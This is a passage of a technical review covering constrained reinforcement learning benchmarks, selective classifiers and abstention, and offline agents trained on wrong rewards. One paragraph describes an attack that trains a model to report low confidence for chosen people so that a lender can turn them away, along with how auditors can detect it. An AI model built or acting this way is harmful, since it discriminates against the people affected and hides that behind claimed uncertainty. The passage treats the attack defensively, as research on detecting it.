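The human also earned more reward than PPO on four of the six tasks, though only barely on Remedy Rush. In Armament Burden, where the player carries weapons back to a delivery zone and incurs a cost for carrying too much, the human earned almost twice PPO's reward at a cost of 43. Tomilin and colleagues point out that a player can discard very heavy weapons far from the zone, which no agent learned to do. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human could use all of the game's controls, while the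 agents had a simplified set. Even so, PPO's reward is clearly not the most that a player can earn, so a loss measured against it may understate how much reward a constrained agent gives up.

On the hardest level, the human earned more reward than PPO-PID on every task, with similar or lower costs. The gap was smallest in Collateral Damage, where the human earned 13 per cent more, and largest in Armament Burden, where the human earned more than three times as much.

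Changing the training schedule gives cleaner evidence, because the task and controls stay the same. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones, and on the hardest level the lights go out at intervals. PPO-PID earned 6.7 after training on that level for 300 million steps. When it trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn, it earned 18.8, and its cost was still about 5. The same schedule raised its reward in Collateral Damage from 11.5 to 15.3. Both agents had the same amount of training, so the original agent's lower reward came from the training method.

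### Limits that should cost nothing

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode and ten training runs for each agent. The next table shows PPO's reward and cost on the easiest level. It also shows how much more or less reward than PPO was earned by PPO-Lagrangian, and by whichever of seven cost-aware methods earned the most while staying within the limit.

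| Task | PPO reward (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian | Best method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100) | −6% | −6% |
| Reacher Reach | 206 (85) | −51% | −14% |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 (15) | +9% | +11% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | −55% | −55% |
| Spider Lift | 16.8 (60) | −8% | −1% |
| Point Push | 64.5 (228) | −59% | −0.3% |
| Point Circle | 127 (45) | −29% | −10% |
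| Humanoid Height | 5,230 (20) | −47% | −7% |

PPO-Lagrangian lost 31 per cent on average, close to its 33 per cent in the Doom tasks. The best method for each task lost 10 per cent, but this somewhat understates the loss because it comes from selecting the best of seven noisy results. On the hardest tasks, the margin of error was about 30 per cent even with ten runs.

Without Humanoid Velocity, the average falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. In that task, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The same behaviour produces both the reward and the cost, so a large intrinsic loss is hard to avoid. On the hardest level, the speed limit is half that on the easiest, and PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 65 per cent lower.

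PPO stayed under the limit of 25 in Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, even though it doesn't take the limit into account. The limit therefore does not bind, at least on PPO's policy, so the multiplier should stay at zero and the constrained agent should do as well as PPO. PPO-Lagrangian did as well as PPO in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. But PPO-PID earned 44 per cent less reward than PPO there, and FOCOPS, which enforces the limit by restricting how the policy may change in each update, earned 89 per cent less. In Humanoid Height, where the robot has to stay under a low ceiling, PPO-Lagrangian earned 47 per cent less than PPO. The limit did not require any of these losses, since PPO's policy complied with it.

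The Humanoid Height result is odd even as an algorithmic loss. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight starts at zero and should rise only when the cost exceeds the limit, but Tomilin and colleagues report that none of the four main methods exceeded the limit during training on this task. The shortfall probably comes from some difference in training other than caution.

Ordinary training settings can affect reward more than the limit does. In Point Push, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. PPO has a setting, unrelated to safety, that restricts how much one update may change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed just under the limit. The constrained agent then earned a quarter more than the unconstrained PPO in the table. Unconstrained PPO might also improve with the new setting, but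 they don't report that result. Still, the 59 per cent in the table is a badly misleading measure of the reward given up to avoid hazards.

The results on the harder levels are more difficult to interpret. PPO-Lagrangian was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task at those levels, but on the hardest one it earned 76 per cent less reward than PPO on average. In Point Push at that level, it earned 88 per cent less than PPO, while FOCOPS stayed within the same limit and earned 18 per cent less, so the choice of algorithm again accounted for much of the difference. Some other results are hard to explain. In Point Goal, for instance, FOCOPS earned 37 on the easiest level and 73 on the next, although the next level has more hazards and PPO's reward fell from 37 to 30. The runs may have used different settings.

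An unused cost allowance is another sign of algorithmic loss, because when a limit binds, the best permitted policy uses all of it, as the robot with the two routes did. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Every method that met the cost limit of 25 earned almost no reward and had a cost between 1 and 2. PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136. Running PPO's policy in one episode out of six and PPO-Lagrangian's in the rest would earn 2.6 on average at a cost of about 24, which is within the limit.

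The same calculation shows a weakness of average limits, which would permit a robot to ignore the rule completely one time in six. That may be acceptable for some harms, but for others a developer would want a limit on every episode or every step. Such a limit can lower the best permitted reward but never raise it.

### What tighter limits cost

Both benchmarks also varied the limit. On the easiest level of the Doom tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept to a higher and a lower limit as well as the default, and earned less under stricter limits. On some tasks, the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit. Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 in the robot tasks. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

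The theory predicts this pattern for the best permitted policies. But the experiments measure learned policies, and algorithmic loss may also grow as limits tighten, since an agent under a strict limit has less room to experiment. So the graphs don't show how much of the steepening comes from the tasks themselves.

The results at a cost limit of zero suggest that difficulty in learning can be the largest source of lost reward. In a strict version of the Doom tasks, any violation either ended the episode or took away most of what the agent had gained. The designers made sure an agent could always avoid every cost. PPO-Lagrangian still earned only 0.01 to 0.15 on four of the six tasks, because it had learned to stand still. PPO, which had no cost signal, earned 3.7 to 18 on the same four, even though it lost episodes to its violations.

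Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the danger of exploring. An untrained agent runs into penalties long before it finds a safe way to earn reward, and it first learns to avoid them by doing nothing. They suggest starting with a generous limit and lowering it to zero during training, but did not test this.

Precipice Plunge was the exception. Under the stricter limit, PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb down with almost no falls and earned 194, compared with 147 under the ordinary limit. The ordinary limit also permitted this careful descent, so the 147 was at least 47 points below the best reward possible under that limit. A stricter limit can never raise the best permitted reward, but it evidently can lead an agent to a better policy than it would otherwise have found.

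### When the agent has to infer what is forbidden

The agents discussed so far received a cost signal whenever they did something wrong. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) hides that signal from its agent, SafeQIL. SafeQIL sees the ordinary reward and has to work out what to avoid from 40 recordings of a human performing the task without incurring any cost. This setting is closer to goal translation than one with a known limit, because the agent is unsure what its instructions rule out.

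SafeQIL handles this uncertainty with a form of pessimism. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a situation resembles those in the recordings, and then replaces the task reward $r$ with

$$p\,r + (1-p)\log p$$

In a familiar situation, $p$ is close to 1 and the agent gets the full reward. When the task reward is 1, the agent gets 0.15 if $p$ is 0.5 and −1.97 if $p$ is 0.1. It also learns to keep its Q-values in unfamiliar situations no higher than an estimate taken from the most similar recorded situation. Offline agents treat out-of-distribution actions in a similar way, but SafeQIL can try actions and see what reward they bring, though it cannot find out whether they were allowed.

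The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, which is the same underlying algorithm without any safety component, and with the human who made the recordings. Costs are again in brackets.

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 (49) | 5.3 (34) | 11.4 (0) |
| Point Circle | 58.8 (392) | 27.1 (29) | 24.3 (0) |
| Car Button | 19.5 (299) | −3.8 (70) | 14.1 (0) |
| Car Push | 1.5 (245) | −0.6 (57) | 7.5 (0) |

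In Point Circle, SafeQIL earned 54 per cent less reward than SAC and incurred more than 92 per cent less cost. The trade-off was much worse in Point Goal, where it earned 81 per cent less reward and incurred only 30 per cent less cost. In the two car tasks, it removed over three quarters of the cost, but its reward fell below zero, so a percentage loss would mean little. Results varied widely between the three training runs. In Car Button, for instance, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was larger than the mean.

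The human demonstrator incurred no cost and still earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. In Car Push, the human earned about five times as much as SAC. At least in those three tasks, then, much of the reward SafeQIL gave up was due to its algorithm rather than the constraint. In Point Circle, SafeQIL earned slightly more than the human, but its cost was above zero.

The methods compared with SafeQIL had similar difficulties. VICRL, which infers a distribution over possible constraints, did better than SafeQIL in Point Circle, with almost the same reward and a cost of 5. But in Car Button it reduced the cost to 35 and its reward fell to −14, far below the reward the human got at zero cost.

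These losses may arise partly because SafeQIL's classifier penalises safe situations that the human never happened to reach. Forty recordings probably leave out many such situations, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from situations the human avoided because they were forbidden. Only the penalty on forbidden situations makes the agent safer.

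## How often must a cautious classifier abstain?

SafeQIL has to act in every situation, even when it can't determine what is forbidden, whereas a selective classifier can leave doubtful cases to its fallback.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier $h$ combined with a confidence score $g$. For an input $x$ and a threshold $\tau$, the output is

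$$(h,g)(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x,h) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual score is the probability that the classifier gives to its own top answer.

The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 X-ray images to several thresholds. It groups the images by how likely the classifier's answer is to be right. The last two columns give the point on the risk-coverage curve if the classifier answers that group and all the groups above it.

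| Images | Chance of a right answer | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 60% | 1% |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 80% | 2% |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 4% |
| 100 | 60% | 40 | 100% | 7.6% |

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. A classifier should abstain if it expects to lose more by answering than by abstaining. If an error costs $L$, a right answer costs nothing, abstaining costs $d$ and the answer is right with probability $p$, it should abstain when

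$$(1-p)\,L > d$$

The cost $d$ includes both the fallback's price and the cost of its mistakes. If an error costs 100, a radiologist who charges 5 per image and gets 5 per cent of them wrong has a cost of $d = 5 + 0.05 \times 100 = 10$. The next table applies the rule to the 1,000 images for fallbacks with different costs.

| Cost of the fallback per image | Abstention rate | Selective risk | Total cost |
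|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | none answered | 500 |
| 3 | 40% | 1% | 1,800 |
| 10 | 20% | 2% | 3,600 |
| 30 | 10% | 4% | 6,600 |
| 50 | 0% | 7.6% | 7,600 |

The same classifier should abstain on all of the images, none of them or some share in between, depending only on the fallback.

A fixed limit on the error rate does not account for this. If a hospital requires an error rate of 1 per cent, the classifier has to abstain on 40 per cent of the images. With a fallback that costs 30, the total is 12,600, which is 6,000 more than under Chow's rule and 5,000 more than if the classifier never abstained.

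The fallback's average error rate can also mislead, because the classifier passes on the images it finds hard, and people may find them hard too. Suppose the radiologist is wrong about 20 per cent of the images in the third group, as the classifier is. The expected loss from passing one on is then 25 instead of 10, while the expected loss from answering is 20, so the classifier should answer.

### The ideal curve

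A classifier could abstain much less if it knew exactly which of its answers were wrong. Suppose it is 80 per cent accurate, so that it gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. If it abstains on the 200 it would get wrong, it is fully accurate at 80 per cent coverage. At 90 per cent coverage it has to answer 100 of the cases it gets wrong, and its accuracy is 800/900, or 88.9 per cent. In general, a classifier with an overall accuracy of $a$ has an ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ of

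$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A classifier with accuracy $a$ must abstain on at least $1 - a/(1-r)$ of its inputs to meet an error rate $r$. The X-ray classifier is right 92.4 per cent of the time, so with perfect knowledge of its errors it could reach an error rate of 2 per cent by abstaining on 5.7 per cent of the images. In the example it has to abstain on 20 per cent.

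Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between the ideal and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because reaching the ideal requires a score that identifies every error in advance. Suppose 60 of 100 images are clear and the classifier always gets them right, while the other 40 are so ambiguous that any answer has an even chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is again 80 per cent. But at 80 per cent coverage, it can at best answer the 60 clear images and 20 ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. To be sure of making no errors, it has to abstain on 40 per cent of the images, rather than the ideal 20 per cent.

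### Why classifiers fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the shortfall $\Delta$ with five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term is the irreducible noise, or how often even the best possible answer would be wrong on the cases the classifier answers. The approximation error measures how far the classifier's answers are from the best possible ones, for instance because the network is too small. The ranking error is the accuracy lost by selecting the wrong cases to answer. It equals the classifier's accuracy on the share $c$ of cases it is most likely to get right, minus its accuracy on the cases it answers.

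The statistical term comes from using a finite test set, and it halves when the set is four times as large. A small sample also makes the threshold inaccurate. If a developer sets the threshold on 100 cases and aims for 80 per cent coverage, the actual coverage will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from the training data.

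The five terms are more useful as a list of causes than as a sum, because they can add up to more than the shortfall. In the example with 40 ambiguous images, suppose the confidence score is useless and the classifier picks at random which 80 images to answer. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, a shortfall of 20 points from the ideal. Better ranking could recover 7.5 of those points, and the other 12.5 come from the ambiguity. But the bound is 27.5 points, because it adds the 7.5 to the 20 points of noise in all the answered cases. At full coverage, every classifier's shortfall is zero, but the noise term is still 20 points.

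The formula for the approximation error also has a flaw. For two classes, it counts a correct "no" predicted with certainty as a full error, which does not match Rabanser and Papernot's explanation of the term.

Their experiments support the list of causes. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the shortfall grew as they added noise, and it was larger for a simple linear classifier than for a small neural network. On photographs that several people had labelled, accuracy at a given coverage was lower for the images whose labels disagreed most.

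Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, the version with 4 billion parameters had an average shortfall of 10.7 points over all levels of coverage. The shortfall was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. Random confidence scores give an average shortfall of $-a \ln a$, which is at most about 37 points, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions. Rabanser and Papernot chose those questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the models may not have known the answers, even if the questions aren't inherently ambiguous.

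### What recalibration repairs

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. Many neural networks are overconfident, and developers often correct this after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. This can make the confidence much more accurate, but it hardly changes how the cases rank by confidence. Since the classifier abstains on the lowest-ranked cases, it abstains on almost the same ones as before.

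Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of answers by confidence when there are more than two classes, but such swaps are rare. In one example from Rabanser and Papernot, it reduces the confidence in one answer from 0.576 to 0.411 and in another from 0.512 to 0.428, so the two change places.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis, gives the results of these experiments for three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows the average shortfall from the ideal and, in brackets, the calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

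| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 8.6 (14.2) | 3.3 (5.2) | 3.1 (6.6) |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 (0.8) | 3.3 (4.5) | 3.2 (5.0) |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 (11.6) | 2.8 (3.4) | 2.8 (4.6) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 6.5 (1.9) | 2.6 (2.6) | 2.6 (3.0) |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but almost none of its shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall by 16 to 24 per cent, because it lowers confidence in cases where the networks disagree. Self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of doubtful examples during training, helped a little.

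Both methods can also change the classifier's overall accuracy, which may account for part of these gains. A more accurate classifier has a smaller shortfall even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying its errors. With random confidence scores, the average shortfall is 18 points at an accuracy of 80 per cent but only 5 points at 95 per cent. Accuracy may also account for part of the difference between the small network and the two larger ones.

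Rabanser and Papernot also tested ranking more directly by training a second, small network to predict a ResNet-18 classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the score is missing information contained in those features. On CIFAR-100, the second network clearly outperformed the ordinary score, with or without temperature scaling, but barely outperformed the ensemble.

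Recalibration is still useful for choosing the threshold. Suppose the X-ray classifier's confidence is 99.9, 99, 95 and 92 per cent for its four groups of images, but its actual accuracy is 99, 95, 80 and 60 per cent. With a fallback that costs 10, the classifier should answer under Chow's rule whenever its chance of being right is at least 90 per cent, so it answers everything, at a total cost of 7,600. After recalibration it abstains on the last two groups and the total falls to 3,600. Recalibration leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged but moves the classifier to the point on it with the lowest total cost.

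### Abstention rates for image classifiers

Rabanser's thesis includes experiments from 2023 on image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise lowers accuracy, so Rabanser and colleagues let the private classifiers abstain and measured how many cases they could answer while being as accurate as an ordinary classifier that answers everything.

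Private classifiers typically needed to abstain on 20 to 30 per cent of cases when privacy protection was weak or moderate. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, they had to abstain on more than 70 per cent at every level of protection. They also had to abstain on more than 70 per cent of a set of traffic signs under the strongest protection. The rates varied widely with the choice of confidence score. The best score compared the predictions the network made at different stages of its training.

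### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

A language model that solves a problem step by step can abstain partway through. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, after every token (a word or part of a word), the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops as soon as this chance falls below the value of the fallback, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. This amounts to applying Chow's rule at every token.

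Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, their rule does at least as well as always answering and as always abstaining. It can still stop too early. Suppose the chance of success is 45 per cent, the fallback is worth 0.5, and the next few lines will show whether the approach works, after which the chance will be either 90 per cent or zero. Stopping now is worth 0.5, while waiting for those lines and then deciding is worth 0.7, because half the time the model continues with a 90 per cent chance and half the time it takes the fallback. They prove that the rule is the best possible only for a model that already chooses the best continuation at every step.

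They tested it with two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The last column gives the ideal accuracy, calculated from the formula above.

| Task and model | Accuracy without abstaining | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered problems | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 87% | 10% | 92% | 97% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 87% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
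| OlympiadBench, Phi-3 | 16% | 90% | 64% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen | 43% | 90% | 91% | 100% |

With perfect error detection, a model could have reached full accuracy on GSM8K by abstaining on 13 per cent of the problems. Phi-3 still made errors when it abstained on 90 per cent of them.

Abstaining on 900 of 1,000 school problems loses about 770 right answers and avoids about 130 wrong ones. If the fallback is worth nothing, this is better than never abstaining only if a wrong answer does at least six times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the competition problems, the same abstention rate loses Phi-3 about 100 right answers and avoids about 800 wrong ones, so abstaining is better even if a wrong answer does only an eighth as much harm as a right one does good.

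Better ranking can greatly reduce the abstention needed for a given error rate. In a further test by Davidov and colleagues, on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, their method removed all toxic responses by abstaining on 30 per cent of the prompts. The best alternative, based on asking the model beforehand whether it could respond properly, had to abstain on 60 per cent. On OlympiadBench with 90 per cent abstention, Phi-3 reached 64 per cent accuracy with the method that monitored its reasoning, and at most 34 per cent with methods that decided whether to abstain before it started writing.

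Davidov and colleagues confirm that changing the estimates without changing their order does not affect accuracy at a given abstention rate. In their experiments, they chose thresholds to produce a target abstention rate and came within about 1.2 percentage points of it on average. A developer who instead sets the threshold to the value of the fallback needs well-calibrated estimates, and Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could be better.

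### Abstention in scientific reasoning

Abstaining may not lower the error rate if a classifier abstains on the wrong cases. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, had six language models break scientific claims and questions into separate conditions. Another model then checked each condition against the evidence, and a fixed rule combined the results into an answer. The confidence score measured how clearly the evidence supported or contradicted a condition.

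The paper concludes that abstention substantially reduces error at moderate coverage. Its results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, don't support this at 80 or 90 per cent coverage. The table shows the error rate on the answered questions.

| Model | Answers everything | Abstains on 10% | Abstains on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
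| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Every model had a higher error rate when it abstained on a tenth or a fifth of the questions than when it answered them all. The increases are small and could be due to chance, since the accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of only about 200 questions. But the results show no sign of the improvement that abstention should bring. With ideal abstention, GPT-5.2's error rate at 80 per cent coverage would be 56 per cent, almost 10 points lower than the measured rate.

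The cause may be the confidence score, which uses only the condition with the clearest evidence. A question can therefore get a high score even if the evidence doesn't cover its other conditions. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that error did fall when the models abstained more often.

The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, look much better, but they are weak evidence of how often a model should abstain when the correct labels vary. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 60.5 per cent to 55.9 per cent with 10 per cent abstention and to 50.6 per cent with 20 per cent, which is as good as the ideal. But when Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system gave the same noncommittal answer to every claim and scored 100 per cent. That is possible only if all the claims they tested had the same correct label, so a system that ignored the evidence would have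 had no need to abstain.

### When the cases change

A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other distortions. The worse the distortion, the further accuracy fell below the ideal curve. The gap also grew when they trained a classifier to detect cancer in tissue images and tested it on images from a different hospital. The ideal curve also falls when a classifier becomes less accurate, so the classifier must abstain even more often to keep the same error rate.

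Suppose the X-ray classifier is used at a new hospital with different equipment. Its confidence scores stay the same, but its accuracy in the four groups falls from 99, 95, 80 and 60 per cent to 97, 88, 70 and 55. At the old threshold it still abstains on 20 per cent of the images, but its error rate rises from 2 per cent to just over 5. If it answers only for the most confident group, it abstains on 40 per cent of the images and its error rate is still 3 per cent. It can't return to 2 per cent unless its scores also distinguish better from worse answers within that group.

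The hospital would not notice this from the abstention rate, which hasn't changed. It would need correct labels for some of the new images, much as the developer of an offline agent needs real trials to choose a penalty.

### Who gets no answer

An average abstention rate can conceal large differences between groups. If 90 per cent of patients belong to one group, a classifier that answers 85 per cent of their cases but only 35 per cent of everyone else's still answers 80 per cent overall. If abstaining means a long wait for a specialist, patients in the smaller group are far more likely to face that wait.

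A classifier's errors on the cases it answers can also be uneven across groups. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, used US census data to predict whether people had high incomes. When an ordinary classifier abstained on the least certain 20 per cent of cases, its accuracy rose from 78 to 83 per cent. But the false negative rate, the share of high earners it labelled as low earners, fell for white men and rose for the other groups. It ended up 40 percentage points higher for black women than for white men.

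Abstention can have this effect if the classifier is less confident in its correct labels for some people than in its wrong ones. Suppose it correctly labels 50 of 100 high-earning women and mislabels the other 50. If it abstains on 30 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones, the false negative rate among the remaining 60 women rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. It compares each person in a group at risk with similar white men and with similar people from other groups, and checks whether the white men are much more likely to have high incomes. This cut the largest difference in false negative rates from 40 points to 20 and lowered accuracy from 83 to 80 per cent. The study measured errors among the answered cases and did not report how often the classifier abstained for each group.

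An organisation could also create unequal abstention on purpose. Rabanser describes an attack that trains a model to report low confidence for chosen people while keeping its predictions correct. A lender could use it to turn away applicants it doesn't want and blame the model's uncertainty. Because the model's confidence for those people is lower than its accuracy, an auditor can detect the attack by comparing the two on a reference dataset, if the dataset includes enough people like them.

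## What happens when a pessimistic agent is trained on the wrong reward?

The offline agents in earlier sections learned from the correct reward. A bad goal translation would give an agent the wrong reward. Pessimism can then help, because it limits how far the agent pursues that reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. For those agents, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On the hopper-medium dataset, an agent trained on the negated rewards scored 91.5, compared with 84.8 for the same algorithm trained on the true rewards and 53.3 for plain imitation.

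The study compared five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of three simulated robots, and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. They train a policy against value estimates that are as unfavourable to it as the data allow. The others were CQL, implicit Q-learning and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from recorded trajectories and has no pessimism setting.

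### A grid world with a key and lava

A small example in the paper shows how an agent can learn the right behaviour from the wrong reward. An agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. Once at the key, it can stay there but gets no further reward. The data contain 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that end when the agent touches the lava.

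Imitation follows the most common route into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm gets 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it is trained on the true rewards or any of the three wrong ones.

Negating the reward makes the lava worth 1 and the key worth −1, so the agent should go to the lava. But episodes that reach the lava end there, so the data contain no next action. The algorithm gives such a dead end the lowest value it allows. Episodes that reach the key have no dead end, because the agent stays at the key until time runs out.

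Suppose the lava is five steps away and the penalty strength is 1. Going to the lava earns 1.04 in negated reward, but the paper's formula gives the dead end a value of −17, for a total of about −16. Going to the key earns −0.92, and the penalties along that well-recorded route bring the total to about −3. The agent goes to the key because the key is the only place where it can stay within its data.

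### The hidden constraint

Li and colleagues call this effect a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a wrong reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves a constrained decision process:

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0$$

The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair that never occurs in the data and 0 for the rest. This constraint arises implicitly, because a pessimistic agent has to do well even if everything outside the data is terrible. That requirement has the same effect as subtracting a large Lagrangian penalty for every unrecorded action. Ni and colleagues make the related point that algorithms that compute their targets only from recorded actions in effect give every other action the lowest possible reward.

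The pessimistic agent can do better than an imitator because its constraint covers the whole future. Every step towards the lava is in the data, so an imitator can take it, but the constraint rules out the route because it leads to a state with no recorded way to continue.

Whether the agent then behaves well depends on which policies satisfy the constraint. If nearly all of them have a high true return, the training reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues call this property of a dataset positive data bias. One source is length bias, where longer recordings are also better, as in the grid world. Another is expert data, because the agent can only stay within the data by acting like the expert.

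A pessimistic agent can do well if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but they do not list CQL or implicit Q-learning among them. Their proof assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do, and it leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

### Scores on the simulated robots

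The table shows ATAC's normalised scores on some of the D4RL datasets and its average over all 15.

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
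| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Average of 15 datasets | 52.6 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 59.4 |

On average, negating the reward lowered the score by 13 points, and the agent still did better than an imitator. Most of the hopper and walker2d datasets have a strong length bias. Episodes end when the robot falls, so longer ones have higher returns. On the expert datasets, ATAC scored within about 3 points of its true-reward score whichever reward it was trained on, but so did imitation.

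The halfcheetah cannot fall, so every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot can stay within the data without running fast. With wrong rewards, the algorithms did no better than imitation in most cases, and ATAC did much worse on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Episodes in that dataset have scores from 0 to nearly 100 but are all equally long, so the agent needs the true reward to tell them apart.

Diverse data had a similar effect on the other two robots. The medium-replay datasets come from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. Negating the reward halved ATAC's score on these datasets. PSPI's score on hopper-medium-replay fell further, from 101.4 to 31.0.

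### Why did CQL fail on walker2d?

CQL seems to be the clearest failure. On walker2d-medium, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random ones and 14.5 with negated ones. It did about as badly on the medium-replay data and kept its score only on the expert data.

CQL's low scores may come from the removal of data rather than from the wrong rewards. Before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the hopper or the walker falls, because an agent could otherwise stay within its data by falling. With these transitions removed but the true rewards kept, CQL scored 2.1 on walker2d-medium. They suggest that the algorithm becomes unstable when no episode has a marked end. ATAC scored 86.4 in the same test, almost the same as with the full data, so this problem does not affect its walker2d results.

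The halfcheetah datasets give cleaner evidence about CQL because nothing had to be removed from them. On halfcheetah-medium, all three wrong rewards lowered CQL's score from 57 to about 43, close to the score from imitation.

Removing the falls from the data also explains part of the most surprising successes. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one, but removing the falls raised its true-reward score to 18.8. The true reward also gives the hopper 1 point for every step it stays upright, so an agent earns a fair score just by not falling. With negated rewards, the hopper stayed upright for 959 of 1,000 steps on average.

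Deleting the falls gives the agent information about the goal. Li and colleagues also tuned the degree of pessimism for each dataset and each reward, testing up to four settings in the simulator and keeping the one with the highest true score. A developer who had unknowingly given an agent the wrong reward could not do this. The scores therefore show how well an agent can do with a wrong reward when someone who knows the right one has prepared the data and tuned the algorithm.

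### Robot-arm tasks

In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm must, for example, open a door or press a button. Each dataset had 110 recordings, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. The table gives success rates on new goals, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Method | True reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% |
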